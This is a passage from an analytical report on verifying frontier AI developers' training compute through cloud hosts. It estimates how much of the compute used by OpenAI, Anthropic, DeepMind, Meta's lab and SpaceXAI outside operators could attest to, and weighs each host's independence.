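The network is Abilene's most promising source of evidence about training. Tomás reports in *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* that Crusoe plans to link hundreds of thousands of chips across all eight buildings through a single network. A developer could then use the whole campus for one training run, and whoever manages the network, presumably Oracle, could see that the buildings were working together.

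Any attestation would have to cover short periods. Epoch AI estimates that the full campus, with 824 MW of IT power, holds 1.02 million H100e. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, it could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a little over three days. A monthly invoice could show that OpenAI had the chips, but an auditor would need daily or hourly records to find a run of that size.

### How outsiders miscounted Abilene

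Epoch AI dates each pair of buildings from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that Abilene had two working buildings and 255,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the time. Buildings 3 and 4 doubled that capacity by late May 2026, and buildings 5 and 6 brought the campus to 764,000 H100e by September. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI dated them to November by assuming they would take as long as earlier ones.

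Such estimates can be far off. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus at four working buildings and about 500,000 H100e. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates buildings 3 and 4 to late May. A single sentence from the cloud operator therefore halved the estimate for April. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the error at a factor of 1.4 or less about 80% of the time.

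Of the seven US Stargate sites in that April survey, Epoch AI has found only Abilene operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* show that the two other Texas sites still had no IT power online in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists that site as under construction in September. The remaining three sites, in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio, were at an early stage in April.

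The Stargate name does not reliably indicate who runs a site. SoftBank is due to own the hardware in Milam County and Ohio, and Oracle is due to own it at the other sites, which heise online describes as lying outside the original joint venture with SoftBank. The phrase "Crusoe's Abilene site" will also become ambiguous, because OpenAI gave up a planned expansion there and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. A power reading for everything Crusoe operates in Abilene would then combine two tenants' usage.

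### CoreWeave's frontier customers

CoreWeave rents compute to several frontier developers. In 2025, OpenAI signed contracts with it worth $22 billion. Meta signed one worth $14.2 billion, which runs to the end of 2031, and added another in April 2026. Anthropic also became a customer in 2026. Microsoft has historically been CoreWeave's dominant customer, and it in turn supplies compute to OpenAI.

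CoreWeave's securities filings disclose the revenue shares of its biggest customers, under labels such as "Customer A", which gives a rough idea of how much each one uses. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that these two were Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI's 20% of CoreWeave's revenue comes to about $1.6 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that Meta pays $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour under its cloud contracts. If OpenAI paid the same, it was renting roughly 120,000 to 150,000 H100e from CoreWeave in early 2026. At those prices, Microsoft's 45% would pay for another 270,000 to 340,000. OpenAI may also have used some of the H100e that Microsoft rented, but we can't tell how many from the revenue shares. CoreWeave could therefore have been running as few as 120,000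 of the H100e that OpenAI used, or several times that number.

The filings also help separate signed contracts from working chips. Spread evenly, Meta's $14.2 billion contract would bring in about $2.3 billion a year. But Meta can't have been paying more than about $800 million a year in early 2026, or it would have accounted for more than 10% of the provider's revenue. So at most about a third of the contracted capacity was in use, and counting the whole contract as covered compute would have included chips that Meta didn't yet have.

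CoreWeave's leases best fit the arrangement of bare metal from a neocloud, judging by how CoreWeave describes its standard service. But a customer that spends $22 billion can presumably negotiate its own terms. Revenue shares and contract totals don't establish who runs the scheduler, whether CoreWeave's monitoring software stays on, or whether CoreWeave may show its records to an auditor. An auditor would have to check each contract for those terms, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic may have agreed to different ones.

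CoreWeave's independence is also in doubt. A customer that Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft made up 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Even if CoreWeave reported truthfully, it might be reluctant to volunteer information that could upset its main customer. CoreWeave depends less on Microsoft as its other customers grow, but those include OpenAI and Meta, which are also developers it might have to report on.

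### The part of OpenAI's fleet that Microsoft runs

Abilene's two buildings and the direct CoreWeave lease account for perhaps 400,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That leaves about 1.3 million, or three-quarters of the fleet, with other hosts. These figures are approximate because the CoreWeave number is from the following quarter.

Microsoft presumably supplies most of the remainder. Epoch AI lists it as one of OpenAI's three principal suppliers, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI used only Microsoft's infrastructure before turning to Oracle. If the servers belong to Microsoft's own cloud, the arrangement is either ordinary cloud rental or a dedicated cluster. If Microsoft buys any of the capacity from CoreWeave, CoreWeave may hold the hardware readings for that part.

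Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude the chips used for this work, which could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or more than 400,000 H100e. Since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these services. This compute would matter for a limit on training mainly if OpenAI could take the chips back and use them for research.

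Nvidia's annual report provides some confirmation that OpenAI gets its chips this way. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed to a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this very likely means OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. But Nvidia didn't identify the cloud companies or the sites, so its statement doesn't help to classify them.

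### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the clearest example of a cluster that a cloud company runs for one developer. OODA Loop relays a press report that Amazon built the Indiana complex exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models. But Amazon calls Rainier an "EC2 UltraCluster", and EC2 is the service through which AWS rents computers to all its customers. Amazon also designed the chips, so Anthropic supplies little besides the training software.

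AWS could detect a frontier training run on Rainier from the volume of traffic between groups of chips, provided it records that traffic and keeps the records. Rainier groups its Trainium2 chips into units of 64, which Amazon calls UltraServers. Fast links called NeuronLinks connect the chips inside each unit, and a separate network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the units within and across data centers. Any job that needs more than 64 chips working together has to send data over EFA, and a frontier training run would need many thousands.

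Amazon also claims "visibility across the entire stack", from the design of the chips to the software and servers. It says this while explaining how building its own hardware helps it find faults and improve performance, so the claim need not conflict with AWS's assurance that its staff can't see into customers' machines. Amazon can know how every part works without knowing which model Anthropic is training. The claim is decent evidence that AWS could measure Rainier closely, but weak evidence that it collects measurements of Anthropic's individual jobs.

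Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana campus had 11 working buildings and around 700,000 chips (471,000 H100e) at the end of 2025. That was about 40% of Anthropic's fleet. In October, AWS's chief executive said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits Epoch AI's count of seven buildings at the time.

Rainier extends beyond Indiana, but outsiders are less sure of its other locations. Amazon says only that it spans multiple data centers in the United States. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, names Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, citing one person familiar with the matter. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland* cover two Mississippi campuses that probably belong to the project, though Epoch AI labels Anthropic's use of both as speculative.

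| Amazon campus | H100e at the end of 2025 | Latest estimate of H100e | Anthropic's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 471,000 | 818,000 (October 2026) | Sole or main user |
| Canton, Mississippi (Madison Mega Site) | 214,000 | 214,000 (July 2026) | Likely, unconfirmed |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | None operating | 171,000 (July 2026) | Likely, unconfirmed |

Amazon's figure for Rainier's total compute provides a rough check on whether Canton is part of the cluster. Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer who leads Trainium's design, told Albergotti that Rainier could deliver 1,300 exaflops, or $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second. At Epoch AI's rating for the chip, this equals 1 million Trainium2 chips, or 657,000 H100e. New Carlisle and Canton together have an estimated 685,000 H100e. The match supports counting Canton as part of Rainier. It leaves almost nothing for Pennsylvania,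 but the site estimates are uncertain enough that Rainier could still include a third campus. AWS could easily resolve this because it knows which customer it bills for the servers in Canton.

### Training at night

Albergotti also reports that most of Rainier's chips serve inference, and that Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more people are using Claude. This appears to come from the same unnamed person and describes October 2025, so it is limited evidence. Amazon's announcement confirms only that Anthropic uses the chips for both training and inference.

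If the report is right, the size of the campus is a poor guide to how much training happens there. If half of the chips trained for ten hours every night, training would take only about a fifth of the campus's chip-hours, and Amazon's invoice wouldn't show that share. An auditor would also have to count active hours instead of calendar days. A 90-night run on that schedule would include 37.5 days of computing, so a calculation from its start and end dates would overstate its computing time by a factor of 2.4.

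A daily cycle might also make training easier to spot. Traffic between UltraServers should rise in the evening, when thousands of them start training one model, and fall in the morning, when they go back to answering separate requests. AWS could compare the two patterns on the same machines, which is a better test than comparing Rainier with another customer's cluster. The comparison would fail if Anthropic stopped pausing its training runs, or if its inference also came to need heavy traffic between UltraServers.

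The report is a little hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If Rainier mainly served users, then much of that work presumably ran on the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Albergotti's source may instead have been describing a busy period soon after the new chips arrived. Either way, an auditor can't assume that the biggest cluster hosts the biggest training run.

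AWS is well placed to attest to Anthropic's use of Rainier, but it isn't a neutral party. Sherwood News puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Epoch AI calls Anthropic by far the largest external customer for Trainium chips. An attestation that damaged Anthropic would hurt both Amazon's investment and its chip business. Oracle isn't neutral at Abilene either, because it took on a 15-year lease for a site that serves only OpenAI and needs OpenAI to keep paying. An auditor might reasonably ask Amazon and Oracle for raw records instead of accepting a signed conclusion.

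### Anthropic's other hosts

Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus and Canton together supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That leaves a similar amount elsewhere, mostly in Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX as providers in 2026, so at least four companies would have to report on its compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic may rent more clusters, because both are looking for smaller sites that they can use immediately. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* relays a CNBC report from September 2026 that they have explored deals for existing facilities of about 20 to 30 MW. Reportedly, both have looked in the Nordic countries and discussed similar sites in the United States, and Anthropic has also looked in the UK. They mainly want these sites for inference, which is easier than training to divide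 among many small clusters.

Small sites would add little to either developer's total, but an auditor couldn't ignore them. A power reading alone couldn't rule out a $10^{26}$ run over 60 days at a 20 MW site, though it could at a slightly smaller one. Full of GB200 chips, a 20 MW site would hold about 24,000 H100e. Ten such sites would hold nearly as much compute as Abilene's first two buildings, but the auditor might need records from ten landlords or cloud companies instead of one.

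## Developers that own their clusters and rent some to rivals

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so a parent's statement about that use would be a self-report. Epoch AI estimates how much each developer was using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
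| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | How Google divides its fleet |
| MSL | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million | How Meta divides its fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 | When new chips started work, and how much cloud capacity it rented |

The high ends of the ranges for DeepMind and MSL are 2.5 and 2.7 times their low ends, while SpaceXAI's range is much narrower. Epoch AI has fairly good evidence of how many chips Google and Meta own, but neither company publishes how it divides them between its AI lab and the rest of its business.

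### How much of Google's fleet DeepMind uses

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 3.73 million H100e of its own TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. It treats 69% of them as working, because new chips take time to install. That leaves 3.42 million H100e to divide between DeepMind and Google's other uses.

Google has disclosed one helpful fact. Its finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and she expected slightly more than half in 2026. She didn't specify whether this was half of the power, the money or the computing capacity. Google Cloud also does more than rent chips to outsiders, since it includes most business use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

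3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

This is almost exactly Epoch AI's median. But the 35% could be anything from 20% to 61%, and the 57% anything from 40% to 81%. Together they put DeepMind's share of the whole fleet between 32% and 67%. If the fleet is 3.42 million H100e, DeepMind's part is between 1.1 million and 2.3 million. Keeping the share at 46% and varying the size of the fleet gives a narrower range, from 1.2 million to 2.1 million. A better count of Google's chips would therefore narrow the estimate somewhat less than a statement from Google about who uses them.

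Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for an expense line that is mostly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and used about 900,000 H100e of its fleet for that work. DeepMind probably pays less for each unit of compute, because Google designs its own chips and no outside cloud company takes a profit. So DeepMind could plausibly have had as much research compute as OpenAI. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence, since Alphabet's figure also covers staff, data, legal costs and philanthropy.

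SemiAnalysis estimated that roughly 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because if half of the compute went to Cloud and 40% to DeepMind's training, only a tenth would be left for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else.

Google can act as an outside host for the part of its cloud that DeepMind doesn't use. Epoch AI's central guess is that this part was 65% of the Cloud half, or about 1.1 million H100e, at the end of 2025. It includes Anthropic's fast-growing rentals. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* describes an October 2025 agreement for up to one million TPUs, which Anthropic expected to add more than a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's average for Google's recent TPUs, a gigawatt is about 1 million H100e, nearly as much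 as the entire part of Google's cloud that DeepMind wasn't using at the end of 2025.

Google could be running Anthropic's work and DeepMind's on the same kind of chip, perhaps in the same building. Its billing system must separate the two, but a power meter would measure them together. An auditor using Google's records to check Anthropic's compute would have to rely on Google to say which servers Anthropic used and which DeepMind used.

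### Meta's recommenders and its rented chips

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, a fifth of it from AMD chips. Epoch AI counts 1.72 million as working and attributes 52% of that to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Most of the rest presumably runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

The evidence for the 52% is thin. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but frontier AI could still get more than half of the AI spending because the core business also buys things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. If 30 points of that 51% are non-AI spending, 21 points are left for recommenders. Recommenders would then get 30% of the AI spending and frontier AI the other 70%.

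Epoch AI also cites offhand podcast remarks from mid-2025 that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to MSL. Epoch AI settles on a range of roughly 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy". Based on that range alone, MSL's share of the owned fleet could be between about 570,000 and 1.4 million H100e.

Classifying workloads would only partly solve this for an outsider. Meta's recommenders are large transformers (the type of model behind chatbots), and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Training one could look like a modest language-model run in power or network data. An inspector would probably need to see job records, which Meta would supply.

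Outside companies do host some of MSL's compute. During 2025, Meta signed its contract with CoreWeave, a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google, and a five-year, $3 billion contract with Nebius, another neocloud. It also reportedly agreed to a $20 billion deal of unknown length with Oracle. Epoch AI thinks that little of this capacity was working by the end of the year. It gives a 25% chance that none was, and its central estimate is 91,000 H100e, about 9% of MSL's total.

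The contracts could eventually matter much more. If the Oracle deal also lasts six years, the four contracts would cost Meta about $7–8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, that money would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Records of MSL's work would then be spread across four companies, one of which, Google, trains competing models.

### Colossus before the rentals

SpaceXAI was a separate company, xAI, until SpaceX acquired it in 2026. SpaceX owns its two main data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100). Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were working by February 2025. With 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, the site reached about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 chips by October 2025 and another 110,000 chips by April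 2026.

The two sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second group was already running, and adds 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for other sites and rented cloud capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia. xAI rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024 to train Grok 2, and SpaceXAI may still use them. If so, Oracle could have attested to about 3% of SpaceXAI's compute.

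Epoch AI's range for SpaceXAI is narrow because SpaceX is now publicly traded and has disclosed chip counts and power capacity. A company can face legal penalties for misleading its investors, so these disclosures deserve more trust than a blog post. But they are still SpaceX's own account, and they cover its capacity, not how it uses that capacity. Outsiders know far more about the number of chips at Colossus than about DeepMind's share of Google's fleet, but that would not help them tell whether SpaceXAI had kept a promise not to train a particular model.

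### What SpaceX rents out, and on what terms

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX describes the contracts as "Cloud Services Agreements" in its share-offering prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The name suggests that SpaceX runs the servers and bills for them, which would make it the cloud operator, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic controls the operating system or schedules its own jobs. In the same passage, SpaceX disclosed that it was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, so that campus holds both SpaceX's own work and servers rented to a rival.

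According to Epoch AI, Google later agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. The chips are presumably Blackwells, or about 280,000 H100e in total. That works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta pays under its long contracts. Reflection AI, a startup that trains its own models, also agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month.

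Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown since May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the original price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic published newer figures in the prospectus for its share offering, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. According to the passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to spend "up to $120.5 billion" over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 940,000 H100e.

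The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and the firm commitment is far smaller. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the first non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. After each period, either company can end that agreement with 90 days' written notice. Anthropic kept these terms when it amended the prospectus on November 10. If either company gave notice on the day each period ended, the contracts would finish around the end of April and the end of June 2027. Even seven months at the full rate, from December to June, would cost less than $22 billion.

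For attestation, the exit clause matters more than the price. If Anthropic promised to limit its training for all of 2027, SpaceX might be able to attest to only the first few months before the lease ended. If SpaceXAI took the chips back mid-year, it would then be reporting its own use of them. Infobae contrasts the exit clause with Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which neither side can cancel in most circumstances. Those providers are therefore likely to still have Anthropic as a tenant, and records of its use, when an auditor asks for them.

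### Using tenants' bills to check the host

Outsiders can also use the rentals to check how much compute SpaceX keeps for itself. Epoch AI put the whole Colossus fleet at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting the about 280,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic had already taken over part of Colossus 2. An auditor with Anthropic's invoices could do this subtraction exactly.

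If the auditor couldn't see the tenants' records, SpaceX could hide some of its own training by listing the chips it used as rented out. With those records, if SpaceX reported that Anthropic had 400,000 H100e and Anthropic's bills showed 300,000, the auditor could ask about the missing 100,000. The two companies could still agree on a false number, but each would have to trust a competitor to keep the secret.

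The result is only an upper limit on SpaceXAI's use. The method would also work less well at Google, where an auditor would need bills from thousands of cloud customers and would still have to separate DeepMind's use from that of search and advertising.

### When to believe a host that competes with its tenant

SpaceX has less reason to collude with its tenant than the financially tied partners that worried Heim and colleagues, since it has a competing model and could gain if Anthropic fell behind. Whether a host's interests make its statement more or less believable depends on what it is reporting:

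| Host's relation to the tenant | If it reports that the tenant complied | If it reports a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Competes with the tenant | More believable, because covering for a rival would hurt the host | Less believable, because the host gains if the rival has to stop |
| Owns shares in the tenant | Less believable, because a breach could lower the value of the shares | More believable, because the report costs the host money |
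| Depends on the tenant's payments | Less believable, because the host could lose a customer | More believable, for the same reason |

Most of Anthropic's hosts fit more than one row. SpaceX, for example, competes with Anthropic and also relies on its money. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that a Bloomberg source identified the customer as Anthropic. That quarter was before the monthly payments were due to reach their full level.

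Which interest is stronger probably depends on what else SpaceX could do with the chips. SpaceX told investors that the rentals let it earn money from idle capacity, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议*. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a breach report that drove Anthropic away could cost SpaceX about $3 billion a month. But *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the deal was short-term "because we might need the compute back". If SpaceXAI needs the chips, losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX much less and slow a competitor.

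This could change within months. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Infobae. An auditor who assessed SpaceX's incentives when a promise began would have to reassess them later.

Google fits all three rows. It competes with Anthropic through Gemini and owns Anthropic shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that Google and Amazon get non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives these the same economic rights as ordinary shares. Having no votes limits Google's influence over Anthropic, but not its incentive to protect the share price.

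The payment terms may make Google slightly more independent than SpaceX. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". If Google reported a breach and Anthropic had to pause a training run, Anthropic would still owe Google the money. But once the firm period ended, Anthropic could respond to an unwelcome report from SpaceX by cancelling with 90 days' notice. An attestation scheme could reduce this pressure by forbidding tenants to cancel within, for example, a year of a breach report, though a tenant might still choose not to renew.

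### Why a rival might report a breach, or keep quiet

If SpaceX and Anthropic have both made the same promise, SpaceX has the clearest reason to look for and report a violation by Anthropic, because SpaceXAI would be at a disadvantage if Anthropic secretly broke the promise at Colossus 1. A cloud company with no frontier model of its own would lose nothing directly. SpaceX would also have the logs it needed to find the violation.

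A rival also has reasons to stay silent. A breach at Colossus would probably bring auditors to Memphis, and SpaceX might not want them near its own servers. If SpaceXAI were also cheating, it might prefer an arrangement where neither company reported the other. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, SpaceX expects to make similar deals with other companies. Some of them might avoid a host that had just reported its biggest customer.

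A host that wanted to escape the agreement could also falsely claim that its tenant had broken it first. Musk's public hostility would make even a true report from SpaceX easier for Anthropic to dismiss. IBTimes UK reports that in February 2026, three months before the first rental contract, he accused Anthropic's Claude models of behavior he called "misanthropic and evil".

For these reasons, SpaceX shouldn't decide whether Anthropic has broken a promise. If every host had to send its records to an auditor on fixed dates, SpaceX couldn't protect its tenant by staying silent, and a report wouldn't by itself be an accusation. The auditor could then compare the records with Anthropic's job logs. This would make SpaceX's motives matter less, though it wouldn't catch records that both companies had falsified in the same way.

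### What the tenant gives away

A developer that rents from a rival already reveals a lot to that rival. SpaceX knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it, and it can probably see how much power they draw. If it also measured network traffic for an attestation scheme, it might be able to tell when thousands of servers started and stopped working on one model. That would give SpaceXAI a rough idea of when Anthropic's next model was coming.

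SpaceX could also estimate the run's size. Using all of Colossus 1 at 35% utilization, Anthropic could perform about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day at 16-bit precision. A 60-day run would come to about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. An auditor would need the same figure to check a limit on training, so any measurement accurate enough for the auditor is also useful to a competitor.

The knowledge could also help SpaceX in negotiations. If the chips were busy day and night, SpaceX could ask for a higher price when the firm period ended, knowing that Anthropic could hardly do without them. Anthropic has raised a similar concern about its other hosts. NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could restrict its access to compute or charge more for it because they are developing competing models.

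Anthropic's models are also at risk, because they have to be on SpaceX's servers to run there. A tenant whose host is a direct competitor would have more reason to insist on a technical barrier like the one AWS claims to have.

Sending the auditor less detailed records would protect Anthropic from leaks to other developers. At 35% utilization, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 12 days on the whole of Colossus 1, so weekly totals could flag a run of that size while revealing little about Anthropic's daily work. Weekly totals wouldn't protect Anthropic from SpaceX, which would have the detailed readings before adding them up. SpaceX would have to keep those readings away from the people who build Grok, for example by having the auditor's own software collect and immediately encrypt them. Anthropic would also want the right to inspect that arrangement, since SpaceX is a competitor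 and could benefit from seeing the readings.

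## Calculating the share of frontier compute covered

Coverage is a weighted count of clusters. Add up the compute of every cluster that passes the chosen tests, and divide by all the compute in scope:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i C_i \times o_i \times v_i \times n_i \times p_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

$C_i$ is the compute of cluster $i$ in H100e. The other four letters are tests, each worth 1 if the cluster passes and 0 if it fails:

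- operator ($o$): an outside company runs the cluster as a cloud service
- visibility ($v$): that company can see enough to check the promise in question
- independence ($n$): it has no disqualifying tie to the developer
- participation ($p$): it has agreed to attest, and its contract with the developer allows it

Because the formula multiplies the four tests, a cluster that fails any one of them adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Suppose a developer uses 300,000 H100e at a cloud provider that passes all four tests, 100,000 at a provider that fails only because it hasn't agreed to attest, and 100,000 in its own building. Coverage is 300,000 ÷ 500,000, or 60%. If the second provider agrees to attest, coverage rises to 80%, even though all the compute stays where it is.

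An analyst who can't tell whether a cluster passes can multiply its compute by the probability that it does. If there were a 50% chance that Oracle's monitoring was switched on at Abilene, the site's 255,000 H100e would count as 127,500. That is reasonable as an average, though the auditor will actually get either all of the site's records or none.

### What to settle before counting

Whose compute belongs in the total depends on the promise. If five developers make a promise to each other, the total is the compute those five use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, MSL and SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out the leading Chinese labs because Epoch AI started with US companies, whose industry it knows better. Those labs still meet Epoch AI's definition of a frontier developer, since they compete on capability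 with fewer resources. The paper also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of their own frontier efforts, which could be large given how much compute the parent companies own.

All the figures also need the same date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a figure that is eleven months old could be too low by a factor of three. Updating one developer's figure but not the others' is worse than using old figures throughout. If an analyst replaced SpaceXAI's end-2025 figure with the 1.1 million H100e it had in mid-2026, coverage would appear to fall from 48% to 44%, but that calculation would leave out the chips Anthropic and OpenAI added in the same months.

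Another choice is whether to measure capacity or use. Epoch AI estimates the chips available to each developer but doesn't model how busy they are. Use would be the better measure for a promise about operations performed, and it could give a different share. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 48% of the capacity and ran their chips at 40% of peak speed, while the other three developers ran theirs at 30%, OpenAI and Anthropic would perform 55% of the operations.

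A promise to slow down research would call for a narrower total that counts only research and training compute. Some evidence is available for the developers that rent their compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI puts research and development at roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The only estimate for DeepMind is a rough inference from Alphabet's accounts, and Epoch AI's models for MSL and SpaceXAI don't separate research from serving users. Such a split would also be hard to apply to particular clusters, since Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

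Whether an operator passes the visibility test also depends on the promise being checked. An operator can use chip-hour bills to check a limit on total compute, but not a limit on a single training run. Public evidence rarely shows whether an operator keeps records more detailed than its bills.

The calculation below starts by applying only the operator test and treats each developer as a single cluster. It gives the share of compute for which someone outside the developer could at least count chip-hours. Participation can't be estimated from hardware data, and actual coverage is zero until an operator signs up.

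### Newer figures, but in dollars

Epoch AI's estimates by developer, released on September 3, 2026, describe the end of 2025. Its *The finances of AI* lists work up to November 24, including a newer comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that comparison measures spending rather than compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

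Converting the dollars into chips requires a price, and the plausible prices are too far apart to give a precise count. Anthropic's third-quarter rate is about $40 billion a year. That would rent 3.4 million H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts, but only 1.0 million at the roughly $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Anthropic pays a mixture of prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts.

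A range of 1.0 to 3.4 million is less precise than any of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The method also fails for DeepMind and MSL because their parent companies mostly don't bill them for cloud computing. The end of 2025 is therefore the latest date with comparable figures for all five developers.

### The estimate for the end of 2025

The last two columns of this table show coverage when one developer's compute is at the low or high end of its 90% interval and the other four stay at their medians.

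| Developer | Median H100e | Who owns most of the chips | Coverage at its low end | Coverage at its high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies | 43% | 51% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent | 53% | 41% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies | 45% | 52% |
| MSL | 996,000 | Its parent | 51% | 43% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent | 48% | 47% |

The medians add up to about 6.13 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that rent nearly everything, have 2.93 million:

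2.93 million ÷ 6.13 million ≈ 48%

The SpaceXAI figure comes from Epoch AI's announcement of the data. The accompanying methodology gives 635,000, which raises the total to 6.15 million and leaves coverage at 48%.

DeepMind's compute is the least certain number in the calculation. It counts toward total frontier compute but not toward the covered share. Varying it across its interval, with the other estimates held fixed, moves coverage between 41% and 53%, while doing the same for OpenAI's compute moves coverage between 43% and 51%. If Google disclosed what share of its chips DeepMind uses, the estimate would therefore improve more than it would from a perfect count of OpenAI's chips.

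Across the five intervals, coverage could range from about 30% (OpenAI and Anthropic at their low ends, the others at their high ends) to about 64% (the reverse).

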